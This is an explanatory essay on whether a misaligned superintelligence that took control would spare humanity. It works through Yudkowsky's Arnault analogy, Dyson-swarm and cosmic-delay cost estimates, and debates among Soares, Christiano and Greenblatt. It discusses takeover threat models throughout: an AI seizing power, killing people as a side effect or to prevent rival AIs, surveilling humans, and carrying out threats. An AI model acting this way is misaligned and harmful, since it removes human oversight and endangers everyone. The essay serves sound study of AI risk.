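# Why the cheapness of sparing humanity does not make a maximizing agent spare it

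## The claim that a large universe leaves room for us

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers fear that such a system could take control of the world and use the planet's matter and energy for its own purposes, and that humans would die in the process. A popular reply is that humans would survive even if an AI took over, because space contains vastly more matter and energy than Earth. An AI that could travel there, on this view, would have little use for our planet and might as well leave us on it.

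The facts behind this reply are sound. Most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere", and the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, as Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, said in a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). Later that year, Axios quoted his prediction that AIs will see little point in staying in our corner and will go where the resources are (*Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert*, 2017). Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, thinks that humans and AIs will compete for land only for a while, and that the AIs will then find better energy in space and may leave most of the Earth to us, with a boundary something like a treeline between the two.

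In the same speech, Schmidhuber said of the sunlight that now misses the Earth, "It's not going to stay like that." This should worry anyone who takes comfort in the size of the universe. To catch the rest of the Sun's output, a civilization would build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors around the Sun that capture nearly all its light. If the builder leaves no gap for the light that now reaches us, the Earth will freeze even if the builder never comes here.

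### Arnault's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (September 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, responds to a claim he hears from "e/accs", people who want AI development to go faster. They claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because there is so much room elsewhere. Earth takes up a little under half a billionth of the sky as seen from the Sun, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for the same share of his $170 billion fortune, which is $77.18. Arnault will not send you the money just because it is such a small part of his wealth.

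Arnault is rich enough to pay $77 without noticing, but that doesn't show that he wants to, and for Yudkowsky the outcome depends almost entirely on what he wants. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after fewer than three billion payments. There are far more possible things to spend $77 on than that, so any particular one would very probably get nothing.

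Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that cared about keeping us alive would do so even in a small solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and a fraction of the sunlight that already falls on the Earth would keep everyone going. So the size of the solar system makes very little difference to our survival, whether or not the AI cares about us.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, some readers objected to the choice of Arnault. One pointed out that he does give to charity, and another put his giving at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Anyone who expected so rich a man to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Other commenters said that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift, and that Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless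 alien species.

The objections are probably right about Arnault. He has human sympathies, which makes him an awkward stand-in for a mind with none. But each objection depends on something Arnault wants, such as a good name or the survival of the aliens. None shows that he would pay for something he has no interest in, which was the comparison's only point. The objections do show how much a very low price matters once there is any sympathy, since even a trace of it might be enough for him to pay $77.

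### Which agents the argument is about

"Superintelligence" covers minds with very different goals, so two narrower terms are useful. A *maximizing agent* always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own goals, however small the difference. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An *indifferent agent*'s goals give no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. The stock example in this literature of an agent that is both is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe.

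An agent can be indifferent to humans without being a maximizer. Such an agent might collect a few gigawatts of sunlight and stop, and we would live. Yudkowsky's answer therefore depends on the agent also being a maximizer, or close to one, and he spends much of the essay on why AI companies would end up building AIs that always go after more.

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Here the term covers only AIs powerful enough to take control from humans. Even an AI whose goals are far from the intended ones could like having people around. It could also dislike people or be indifferent to them.

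The *reservation* here means the resources left to existing humans for their own use, such as the Earth and the sunlight that reaches it. The *loss from the reservation* is what the agent gives up by leaving it, as a fraction of everything the agent could otherwise use. What it could use may extend far beyond the solar system. The *reachable universe* consists of the galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could still get to before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach. Galaxies are continually passing out of reach, so delay also reduces what the agent can use, and an agent that wants as much as possible has reason to hurry.

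### Three questions

People who argue about whether a superintelligence would spare us are often arguing about different things. There are at least three questions here:

- What would an indifferent agent do with us, given that sparing us is cheap but not free?
- Would the AIs that people actually build be indifferent?
- Would anyone else (humans, a distant civilization, somebody running the AI in a simulation) pay an indifferent agent to spare us?

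People can easily slide from one argument that an AI would spare us to another in the middle of a discussion. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that an AI would not give up sunlight for no reason, they answer that it will love us like a parent, and when they hear why it would not, they answer that the solar system is large.

His essay is mainly about what an indifferent agent would do. It has passages on trade, but at the end he says he set out to refute only the step from "the solar system is large" to "superintelligences will leave us alone even if they are not aligned". One commenter described the scope well, saying the essay is for people who grant that the AI won't value us but deny that our deaths follow.

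Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Yudkowsky's frequent co-author, had addressed a similar objection the year before in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), written as a conversation with an imagined sceptic. The sceptic asks why the AI wouldn't mine asteroids, since Earth has so little energy. Soares replies that it can take the asteroids, the Sun and the biosphere, and that whether it takes the biosphere depends only on whether doing so yields more energy than it uses. He adds that, apart from energy, the AI would have reason to kill us because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a rival. When the sceptic suggests that the AI might care about us a tiny bit, Soares says that getting it to do so is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, and declines to argue the point there.

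When commenters pressed him, he wrote that the point about indifference does not by itself establish that we will probably all die. He said that conclusion also requires the claim that AIs are unlikely to care about us at all.

A person can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about indifferent agents and still expect to survive. Several well-informed people hold roughly this view. In a comment on Soares's post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave very rough odds for what happens if a misaligned AI takes over. He first put the chance that it kills more than 99% of people at 50%. He later lowered that to about 20%, and put the chance that it kills more than half at about 40%. He thought the AI might spare people because someone might offer it something in return, or because it might be slightly cooperative or kind. He also called it "totally insane" to depend on any of this.

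### The same question for a benevolent agent

The argument so far also applies to agents that are not machines and whose goals are not silly. A *strict total utilitarian*, for example, ranks outcomes only by the sum of welfare in them and accepts no other duty or limit. Such an agent is benevolent in a real sense, and it is not indifferent to humans, because their happiness counts towards its total.

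But human happiness takes a lot of resources, including bodies, farmland and a warm planet. If the same matter and energy could support more welfare in another form, such as computers running extremely happy minds, then reserving them for humans lowers the total. The loss is a minute fraction of what the universe could hold, but a strict total utilitarian has no rule for ignoring small losses and no duty to the people who were here first.

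In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that the paperclip maximizer, "Clippy", looks a lot like a total utilitarian. Each wants to fill the universe with one optimal pattern, which existing creatures are unlikely to fit. A utilitarian could also use your atoms to make "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith concludes that acting on utilitarianism would kill everyone too, "at least in theory, and given enough power".

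Carlsmith is not predicting that human utilitarians would do this, and he hopes that even vastly more powerful humans would not. He thinks decent people are held back by what he calls niceness, which involves giving some intrinsic weight to what other agents want. The aliens don't want to die, and that is a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of how they use their planet. If Carlsmith is right, giving an AI a benevolent goal would not be enough to protect us. The AI would also need some regard for the people already here, which a welfare maximizer can lack just as a paperclip maximizer can.

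### How the debate developed

The best-known sentence in this debate is from a chapter that Yudkowsky (2008) wrote for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". By 2016 he was putting the point in economic terms. He challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of a list of statements about unfriendly AI he denied, and Caplan (2016) answered them point by point. One was that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but that leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost". This raises the question of how much the maximizer would lose by sparing us.

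Soares discussed possible reasons an AI might spare us in a series of posts. In 2022 he denied that decision theory, the study of how rational agents choose, would lead a misaligned AI to share the universe with us. *But why would the AI kill us?* followed in 2023, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to it at length, telling Soares to use numbers. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing us, and argued that even a tiny preference about humans, in either direction, would outweigh that gain. The real dispute was therefore about whether AIs would have such a preference, which Soares had not addressed. Christiano still thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people, with war among AIs a likelier cause than indifference.

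The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano almost entirely. He added that it is deceptive to say we will almost certainly be killed if that is false, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. Soares rejected the charge, but said he was not highly confident that humanity would be denied a small future somewhere, such as on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had not thought about it much, because what mattered to him was the rest of the universe.

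Soares and Christiano debated again that year under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, which argued that AIs will not come to care about other beings by default. Christiano said he did not dispute that narrow claim, but wanted to "keep picking a fight" about whether an AI would care so little that it just kills everyone.

When Yudkowsky's Arnault essay was posted on LessWrong in 2024, much of the criticism was that it ignored Christiano. Some readers also complained that the title was misleading because it seemed to be about all superintelligences, and it was later changed. Three follow-up posts appeared within about a week. The first collected the arguments for and against AIs being slightly kind. The second argued that a possible simulator could get an AI to spare us, and the third argued that gains from trade would protect us no better than they had protected horses.

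The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarized it on the podcast Clearer Thinking before the release, saying that if AIs don't care about us at all and are using the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The book also argues for the two conditions themselves. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, lists "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions the chapter answers, and adds that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. Under *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they answer, "Not in the way that matters." In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They don't claim certainty,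 but they think it overwhelmingly likely that the AI would kill everyone.

Reviewers mostly criticized other parts of the case. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* found that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states", because it relies on two barely defended premises. Lawfare's review named three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. A reader can doubt the book on all three and still agree that an indifferent superintelligence, once in control, would not leave a gap in its swarm for us.

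The dispute continued in 2026. In March, 80,000 Hours published *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, which presented the book's argument in a video and listed critiques by Carlsmith, the philosopher Will MacAskill and others. The same year, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduced Soares as someone who had not moved on when the public did. By contrast, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats human survival as likely if AI development continues on its current course, though with relatively few resources and no say over the rest of the universe. Its reasons are that AIs may value our welfare at least slightly and that keeping us would take so little of their resources.

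## What leaving humanity alone would cost

Most people in this debate agree that an AI with the whole reachable universe to draw on would give up only a small fraction of its resources by sparing humanity, though how small is less clear. The figure people quote most often, the Earth's share of the Sun's light, is solid but is probably one of the smaller losses. The AI would lose more if looking after us delayed the launch of its probes.

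### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light gets as far as the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is our distance from the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of that light with an area of πr², where r is the Earth's radius. Our share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r/d)² / 4

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky got the same figure for his Arnault comparison from an OpenAI model, then checked its rough size by hand.

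The AI would have to give up at least this much light to keep the Earth as bright as it is now. A real swarm might waste more, because the Earth moves. Collectors nearer the Sun travel round it faster than we do, so they would keep passing between us and the Sun. The simplest remedy is a permanent gap along the Earth's whole orbit, which means that every collector turns edge-on whenever it crosses the narrow band that the Earth moves through in a year. At our distance from the Sun, that band is 2πd long and 2r wide. As a share of the sphere, it is

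(2πd × 2r) / 4πd² = r/d

or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This is nearly 100,000 times the light that the Earth actually receives. The AI could avoid almost all of the waste by having each collector turn, or steer aside, only when the Earth is really behind it.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but its face is about a hundred times as wide as the Earth. Light reaches us from all of it, so collectors close to the Sun would have to leave a wider gap. For a swarm at Mercury's distance, the permanent band would take up about 0.7% of the sphere. Most of the light passing through it would miss us, and the AI could catch that light with more collectors farther out. It could also use mirrors to send light to the Earth. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a question posted on LessWrong, mentions that an AI nice enough to leave the Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using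 few resources.

A swarm built outside Earth's orbit would not need a gap, but it would trap heat. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports a calculation that a complete swarm there would warm the Earth by 140°C.

A gap in the swarm would slow the AI down very little. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated the energy needed to launch self-copying probes at every reachable galaxy. If the part of the probe that does the copying weighs 30 grams, a full swarm could supply that energy in six hours or less, depending on the type of rocket. Going without the Earth's exact share of sunlight would add about ten millionths of a second to those six hours, and the wasteful 0.7% gap would add less than three minutes.

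These times depend heavily on the weight of the probes. If the copying part weighs 500 tonnes, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, the launches could take 11,400 years. The Earth's exact share would still add less than three minutes, but the wasteful gap would add about 80 years, so the AI would have a good reason to steer its collectors properly.

### Why delay costs more than sunlight

The Sun's light matters to the AI mainly while it is building and launching its probes. After that, the Sun is one of the many stars the AI could reach. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) estimates that a civilization setting out today could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies. These galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and give out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light. The Earth catches about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the total. Even if the AI left us the entire Sun, it would give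 up at most one star in 10²¹.

The reachable universe is shrinking. Its radius is now about 16.5 billion light years and falls by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the volume shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion a year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The proportion is almost the same for probes that travel well below the speed of light.

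One month's delay therefore loses one part in 60 billion, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. That is a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars. It is about three billion billion times as large as the Earth's share of all that starlight.

The loss from the reservation depends mostly on how long we would delay the AI. At Ord's rate, a delay of a little under two days loses a trillionth of the reachable universe, and a delay of five years loses a billionth.

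Ord sees little reason for a civilization to rush. If a year of extra work made its probes faster by even one part in 5 billion, the added speed would make up for the delay. An AI might well delay its launch for the same kind of reason. If it was going to spend a year improving its probes anyway, and leaving us alone did not slow that work, it would lose no galaxies by sparing us during that year.

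### How long we would hold it up

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". That makes the loss between one part in 60 billion and one part in 5 billion, which is inside his range of a trillionth to a billionth. He also said that on MIRI's picture of AI development, which he finds implausible, the delay would be more like hours or days. A one-day delay would mean a loss of less than a trillionth. On this reasoning, people who expect AI to develop extremely fast, who are often the most worried about it, should also expect the smallest loss from sparing us.

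Greenblatt reaches similar numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that this delay would be the AI's main loss. The loss also depends on what the AI preserves. It could preserve the Earth's environment, let its industry boil the oceans while people lived in shelters, or keep people only as "uploads", software made by scanning their brains.

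| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's guess at the loss | Delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth and its environment | Probably less than a billionth | Less than five years |
| People in shelters | Between the other two | Between the other two |
| Uploads only | Around a trillionth, possibly less | About two days |

Energy has very little to do with these differences. At Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts per body, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. That covers only the energy in their food. If crops turned one percent of the light they received into food, growing enough would take a hundred times as much light, still only about one part in 2,000. The delay to the AI would come from building the shelters and moving everyone into them before the surface became unlivable.

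Uploads would take up hardly any room. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that the connections in a human brain take up about 100 terabytes, and calculated that a gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros, could hold the population of Britain. By their numbers, all of humanity would fit in about 130 grams. But the AI would still have to scan eight billion brains, and a delay of less than two days would lose it a trillionth of the universe. Greenblatt also counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection, so the option that uses the fewest resources might not spare everyone.

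Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a Dyson swarm gives some idea of why sparing the Earth would cause delay even if most of the building happens in space. It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power the mining of the planet. The mined material becomes more collectors, which power more mining. They assume that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On that assumption, Mercury is gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

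Almost all of the growth in this plan takes place far from the Earth. What happens here matters mainly because it affects how much equipment the AI can first send to Mercury. Suppose that protecting us halved that first shipment. If the equipment on Mercury doubled at a steady rate, the AI would need one extra doubling to catch up, regardless of the final swarm's size. If each doubling took a month, protecting us would delay the AI by a month. A superintelligence might achieve a much faster cycle than Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year one, which would make the delay shorter.

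The AI could also gain a little time by burning the biosphere for fuel, though Christiano called this gain a rounding error. Soares recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, an AI already collecting all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would save about ten days. A finished swarm would collect the same energy in less than half a millisecond.

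Some numbers in this debate are more reliable than others. The Earth's share of sunlight follows from geometry, and nobody disputes it. Ord's rate of loss comes from the standard model of cosmology, which fits the evidence well, but he warns that his limits might not hold if the expansion of space stops accelerating. The loss from delay could then be much smaller. The month, the billionth and the trillionth are guesses. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives them from a model of how an AI's industry would grow, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Their agreement is only weak evidence, since Greenblatt had taken part in the discussion where Christiano gave his numbers.

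### Heat, war and impatience

Christiano thinks we are in more danger from the by-products of fast industrial growth than from a Dyson swarm. Heat alone would become a problem quite quickly. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts by Ord's count, roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth radiates heat into space at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If industry on the ground grew a hundredfold, its waste heat would therefore warm the planet by about 0.7°C, even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. Ten-thousandfold growth would warm the planet by more than 50°C.

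An industry that doubled every month would get from the first of these levels to the second in about seven months. To keep the Earth livable, the AI would have to stop expanding here fairly early and do the rest of its growing in space. If it housed people in shelters, it could keep expanding on Earth for longer, which is one reason to expect that it would give up less this way than by preserving the environment.

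The AI might also want the Sun's material, not only its light. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, fuel and other machinery. In that case, leaving a gap in a swarm would not be enough. The AI could light the Earth artificially, or it could leave the Sun alone and start at another star. The nearest is 4.25 light years away, so starting there would delay the AI by at least 4.25 years. At Ord's rate, it would lose a little under a billionth of the reachable universe. Even if the AI left us the whole solar system, it might lose no more than the upper end of Christiano's range, provided that it could send off a small first probe without using much of the solar system's material.

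These figures are all for an AI that nobody is threatening, and war could change them enormously. Suppose two AIs are fighting over the reachable universe, and a two-day lead would raise one side's chance of winning all of it by one percentage point. Those two days are then worth a hundredth of the universe to that AI, about ten billion times what they would be worth without a rival. It might strip the Earth for a small advantage that it would otherwise barely notice. This is why Christiano fears war among AIs more than indifference.

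Greenblatt makes a similar exception for AIs that are caught in an industrial race and cannot coordinate. It is hard to say whether they could coordinate. One commenter on Soares's post thought several AIs could agree to divide the universe between them. Such an agreement would remove the wartime reason for killing us, although the commenter's point was that the AIs might forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

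An AI without rivals could also be in a hurry if, like many people, it valued benefits less the later they arrived. If it valued everything 5% less per year of delay, waiting a month would lose it about 0.4% of the total, over 200 million times what the lost galaxies are worth. Much milder impatience would also matter. Greenblatt worries about AIs that would lose more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and a discount of about 0.001% a year is enough for that. He adds that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, since a very impatient AI would care less about something that takes a long time to win and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

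### The cost of guarding us

An AI that spared us would also have to stop us from building the rival that Soares worries about. He thinks it would be easier to take humanity apart than to monitor everyone well enough, especially when people would be trying to get around the monitoring. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*

Another commenter on the post pointed out that guarding us would take few resources compared with feeding us, even if an AI kept several superintelligent police for every human. If each person's guards used a kilowatt, ten times what a human body uses, the total would be 8 trillion watts, or about two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output.

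How often the guards would fail matters more. If leaving us alive gave us a one-in-a-billion chance of taking everything away from the AI, its expected loss would be as large as the loss from five years' delay. The guards would have to be extraordinarily reliable to keep that loss small. Christiano thinks they could be. He guesses that even a moderately advanced civilization could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion.

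That seems plausible for an AI that already controls the world's factories, power plants and computer chips, because people without chips are not going to build a rival superintelligence in secret. It is much less plausible for an AI that is still trying to take over, or has only just done so. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win, and that it might carry out threats to make humans back down. Greenblatt agrees that killing people could help an AI seize or keep power, but notes that the AI could also have reasons to kill fewer of them, such as keeping human allies while it needs their help.

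## Why a low price is not a reason to pay

Imagine a maximizing agent that has already taken control of the world and has nobody left to fear. It can use everything within its reach, which comes to R units of resources. Or it can spare us and lose a fraction c of that, which leaves it (1 − c)R. Let u(R) be the value, by the agent's own goals, of what it can do with R. If the agent is indifferent to humans, the argument has four steps:

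1. The agent picks the option with the higher value by its own goals.
2. Human survival neither adds to that value nor takes anything away, so the agent compares the two options only by the resources they leave it.
3. The agent can always do at least slightly better with more, so u(R) > u((1 − c)R) for every c above zero.
4. The agent takes everything.

The conclusion is the same whether c is a half or a billionth of a billionth. A smaller c means the agent gains less by taking the reservation, but the agent has nothing to weigh against that gain. People do ignore very small gains, because collecting them is more trouble than they are worth. But c should already account for that trouble, since it is what the agent gets by taking the reservation minus whatever it spends on taking it. A maximizing agent therefore wants to take the reservation whenever c is greater than zero.

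The argument still holds if the agent values each extra galaxy less than the one before. Suppose u is the logarithm of R, so that each doubling of the agent's resources adds the same amount of value. Gaining the last sixty-billionth of the reachable universe then adds about 0.00000000002 to u, which is still more than zero. The argument would fail at this step only if u stopped rising altogether, as it would for an agent that wanted only a certain amount and already had it. Whether powerful AIs would be like that is a separate question.

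### If sparing us were free

When c is exactly zero, the two options are worth the same to an indifferent agent, and the argument doesn't predict which it will choose. Anything could break the tie, including a liking for humans far too weak to make the agent give up anything for them.

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes a preference for humans that only breaks ties, so an AI that had it would not give up any resources to keep them. The commenter thinks a large majority of AIs would choose a world with humans over an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are so central to the data that AIs learn from. But the same AIs might still prefer one more solar system of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, to a solar system with people in it. The commenter roughly estimates that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable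 for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers would do in three billion years.

Exact ties are also unlikely. Even a perfectly narrow gap in a Dyson swarm would delay the launch of the probes by about ten millionths of a second. It is easier to see how c could fall below zero, so that taking the reservation would leave the agent worse off. An indifferent agent would then leave us alone for its own benefit. A payment from someone else would have this effect, if anybody were offering one, for as long as it was worth more to the agent than the Earth.

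### What else the resources could do

The agent decides whether to make the reservation by comparing it with the best other use of the same resources. It has no reason to compare the reservation with the whole, as we do when we call a billionth negligible, because it will have the other 999,999,999 parts whichever option it picks. A paperclip maximizer would use the remaining part to make paperclips, since the reservation produces none.

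As Yudkowsky's point about Arnault's random gifts shows, it would help little if the agent were careless with its resources. If a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of them, the agent could make 60 billion gifts of that size, but forty yes-or-no decisions about what to do with a planet already allow for about a trillion plans. If the agent picked among those plans at random, any one of them would have roughly a 5% chance of getting a gift. With sixty decisions, the chance would be about one in 20 million.

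Unlike a random item on a list, humanity already exists, and the agent could spare us by doing nothing to us. That would matter to an agent that gave some weight to leaving things as they are, but an indifferent maximizer gives no weight to the present arrangement of the Earth's atoms. Its industry could also kill us through heat or lost sunlight without any decision to attack us.

### Three kinds of caring

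If the agent does care whether we live, how few resources it would take to spare us may matter a great deal, depending on what form its caring takes.

With *fixed-weight caring*, the agent values human survival at a set amount w, which a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs. Suppose it values everything else in simple proportion to the resources it uses, and measure w in the same units, such as stars. Sparing us is worth (1 − c)R + w and killing us is worth R, so the agent spares us only if

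w > cR

The right-hand side is an absolute amount. It grows as the agent gets richer, even if the fraction c stays the same.

With *fixed-share caring*, the agent is willing to spend a set fraction of its resources on human survival, however rich it is. One agent that behaves like this values its resources by their logarithm and adds a bonus a if humans live. It spares us if

log((1 − c)R) + a > log R

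R cancels out, which leaves a > −log(1 − c). When c is small, −log(1 − c) is almost exactly c, so the agent spares humanity whenever a is greater than c.

The same rule holds without diminishing returns. Suppose an agent values resources in simple proportion to their amount, but values everything it builds a fraction a more if humans are still alive. Sparing us is then worth (1 + a)(1 − c)R, compared with R for not sparing us, so R again cancels out. When a and c are small, the agent spares us if a is greater than c.

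An agent under an *absolute prohibition* on killing first throws out every option that involves killing people and then picks the best of what remains. It never compares c with anything, so it would follow the rule however large c was. The rule still needs careful wording, because an AI that did not count blocking the Sun as killing could obey it and still let us freeze.

### A month's delay

If sparing us delays the agent by a month, as Christiano guessed, the agent loses about a quarter of a galaxy. For a galaxy like ours, that is some 25 billion stars.

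An indifferent agent will not wait, and an agent with fixed-weight caring will wait only if it values our survival more than 25 billion stars. That is about three stars for each of the roughly eight billion people alive, so an AI that valued each human life as much as one star would still kill everyone to avoid the month's delay.

This threshold is easy to underestimate. A reader on Redwood Research's site tried to describe an AI that cares about us just enough to spare us. It loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, and each star it can use is worth 1,000. Killing all eight billion of us would therefore lose it as much value as eight million stars. A month's delay would lose it about three thousand times as much, so it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to spare us. The reader had concluded that it would slow its industry down rather than kill us, because the deaths would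 lose it far more than the solar system is worth to it, though far less than the whole reachable universe.

For an agent with fixed-share caring, the number of stars doesn't matter. To spare humanity, it needs a share greater than one part in 60 billion, so a billionth is about sixty times enough and a trillionth is too little.

The agent's losses in the table below differ enormously. Leaving the gap for sunlight loses it about a tenth of a star, nearly all of it because the lightest probes launch slightly later. The last column uses the earlier example of a war between AIs, in which a two-day lead is worth a hundredth of everything.

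| Kind of agent | Leaves a gap for sunlight? | Accepts a month's delay? | Gives up a two-day lead in a war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | No | No | No |
| Fixed weight of eight million stars | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed share of a billionth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Absolute prohibition on killing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent with the fixed weight would leave us our sunlight, because the light that reaches the Earth is the same small amount however large the universe is. But the loss from delay grows with the universe. If the reachable universe held ten times as many stars, a month's delay would lose 250 billion of them, and the agent would have to care about us ten times as much to wait. So a bigger universe gives this kind of agent more reason not to wait for us, contrary to the popular reply that we are safe because space is so big.

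Milder diminishing returns give results in between. If the agent valued its resources by their square root, its weight on our survival would only have to exceed about a millionth of what a single galaxy would be worth to an agent that had nothing else. That threshold is hundreds of thousands of times lower than the one without diminishing returns. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast the value of extra galaxies falls off, which nobody knows for an AI that doesn't exist yet.

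The formulas also assume that the agent can get what it values only by sparing us. Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay suggested that an AI might satisfy its liking for humans with an imitation that takes fewer resources, as a plush toy can satisfy the wish for a pet. If the imitation gave the agent the same w, the agent would make it instead of sparing us. So for its caring to give it a reason to spare us, the agent has to care about the people who are actually here.

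### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt wrote in the essay that "extremely small amounts of motivation" could be enough to stop an AI's industrial growth from killing large numbers of people. A commenter replied that an agent that cares slightly about something won't necessarily give it a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even someone who likes some variety might buy only their five favourite fruits and never buy apples, their tenth favourite.

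The commenter thought that slight caring would fail to save us by default, because a galaxy is worth a great deal even to an owner of billions of galaxies. In the commenter's view, slight caring succeeds only if the AI has some extra feature, such as steep diminishing returns or a taste for variety. Greenblatt had instead treated the reasons slight caring might fail as exceptions to the general rule.

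The commenter also doubted that an AI would spare us through occasional lapses, in which it picks something other than what it values most. A single lapse might favour us by luck, but preserving the Earth takes a long plan, and the AI could return to its preferred option at every step. If each of five steps required an independent one-in-a-hundred lapse, the chance of completing the plan would be one in ten billion.

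Greenblatt answered that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. By slight caring he meant being willing to devote between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources to something, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He called the peaches case a slight *preference*, and agreed that the vast amount the AI would have to give up could outweigh a preference like that. He was predicting that the AI would make small sacrifices in the decisions it actually faces, and he thought this was a natural way for caring to work.

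He conceded that an AI whose goals concern only the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans, since it would have no reason to favour them merely because they "happened to be using the matter/energy to start with". He doubted that AIs would be like that, because people aren't. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

Refusing to kill in exchange for a galaxy is weaker evidence for fixed-share caring than it looks. The person who refuses might be willing to spend a fixed share of their wealth to avoid killing, but they could equally place a very large fixed weight on not killing, or hold an absolute prohibition against it. All three would lead them to refuse. Telling them apart would require making the person vastly richer and seeing whether their answer changed, which no one has ever been able to do.

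The commenter granted that caring by shares describes some human behaviour well, and that it also fits a mind that works like a parliament, in which each of several motives controls part of the resources. But the commenter thought it a poor fit for a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful actions. Someone else in the discussion found it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share human scope insensitivity, our habit of caring about as much for a large number of things as for a small one. This person argued that an AI with that habit in general would be much worse at many tasks. Greenblatt replied that he did not think it obvious that advanced minds would care only about the final arrangement of matter, and in proportion to its amount.

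Greenblatt is right that his description doesn't require diminishing returns, since an AI that valued everything a little more in a universe with humans would also meet it. But the commenter is right that slight caring doesn't turn into a fixed share by itself. Something in the AI's training would have to give its caring that form, and the fact that sparing us would take few resources doesn't make this more likely.

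Even an AI that does give each thing it cares about a share of its resources might not spare us. A different commenter pointed out that it might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cares about us. At most 60 billion causes could each have a share large enough to cover a month's delay, so if more had an equal claim, the AI couldn't wait a month for each of them. Greenblatt's own worry was that an AI might want to save us and never get round to it, just as people and organizations are bad at acting on tiny, easy priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. He thought this plausible but unlikely.

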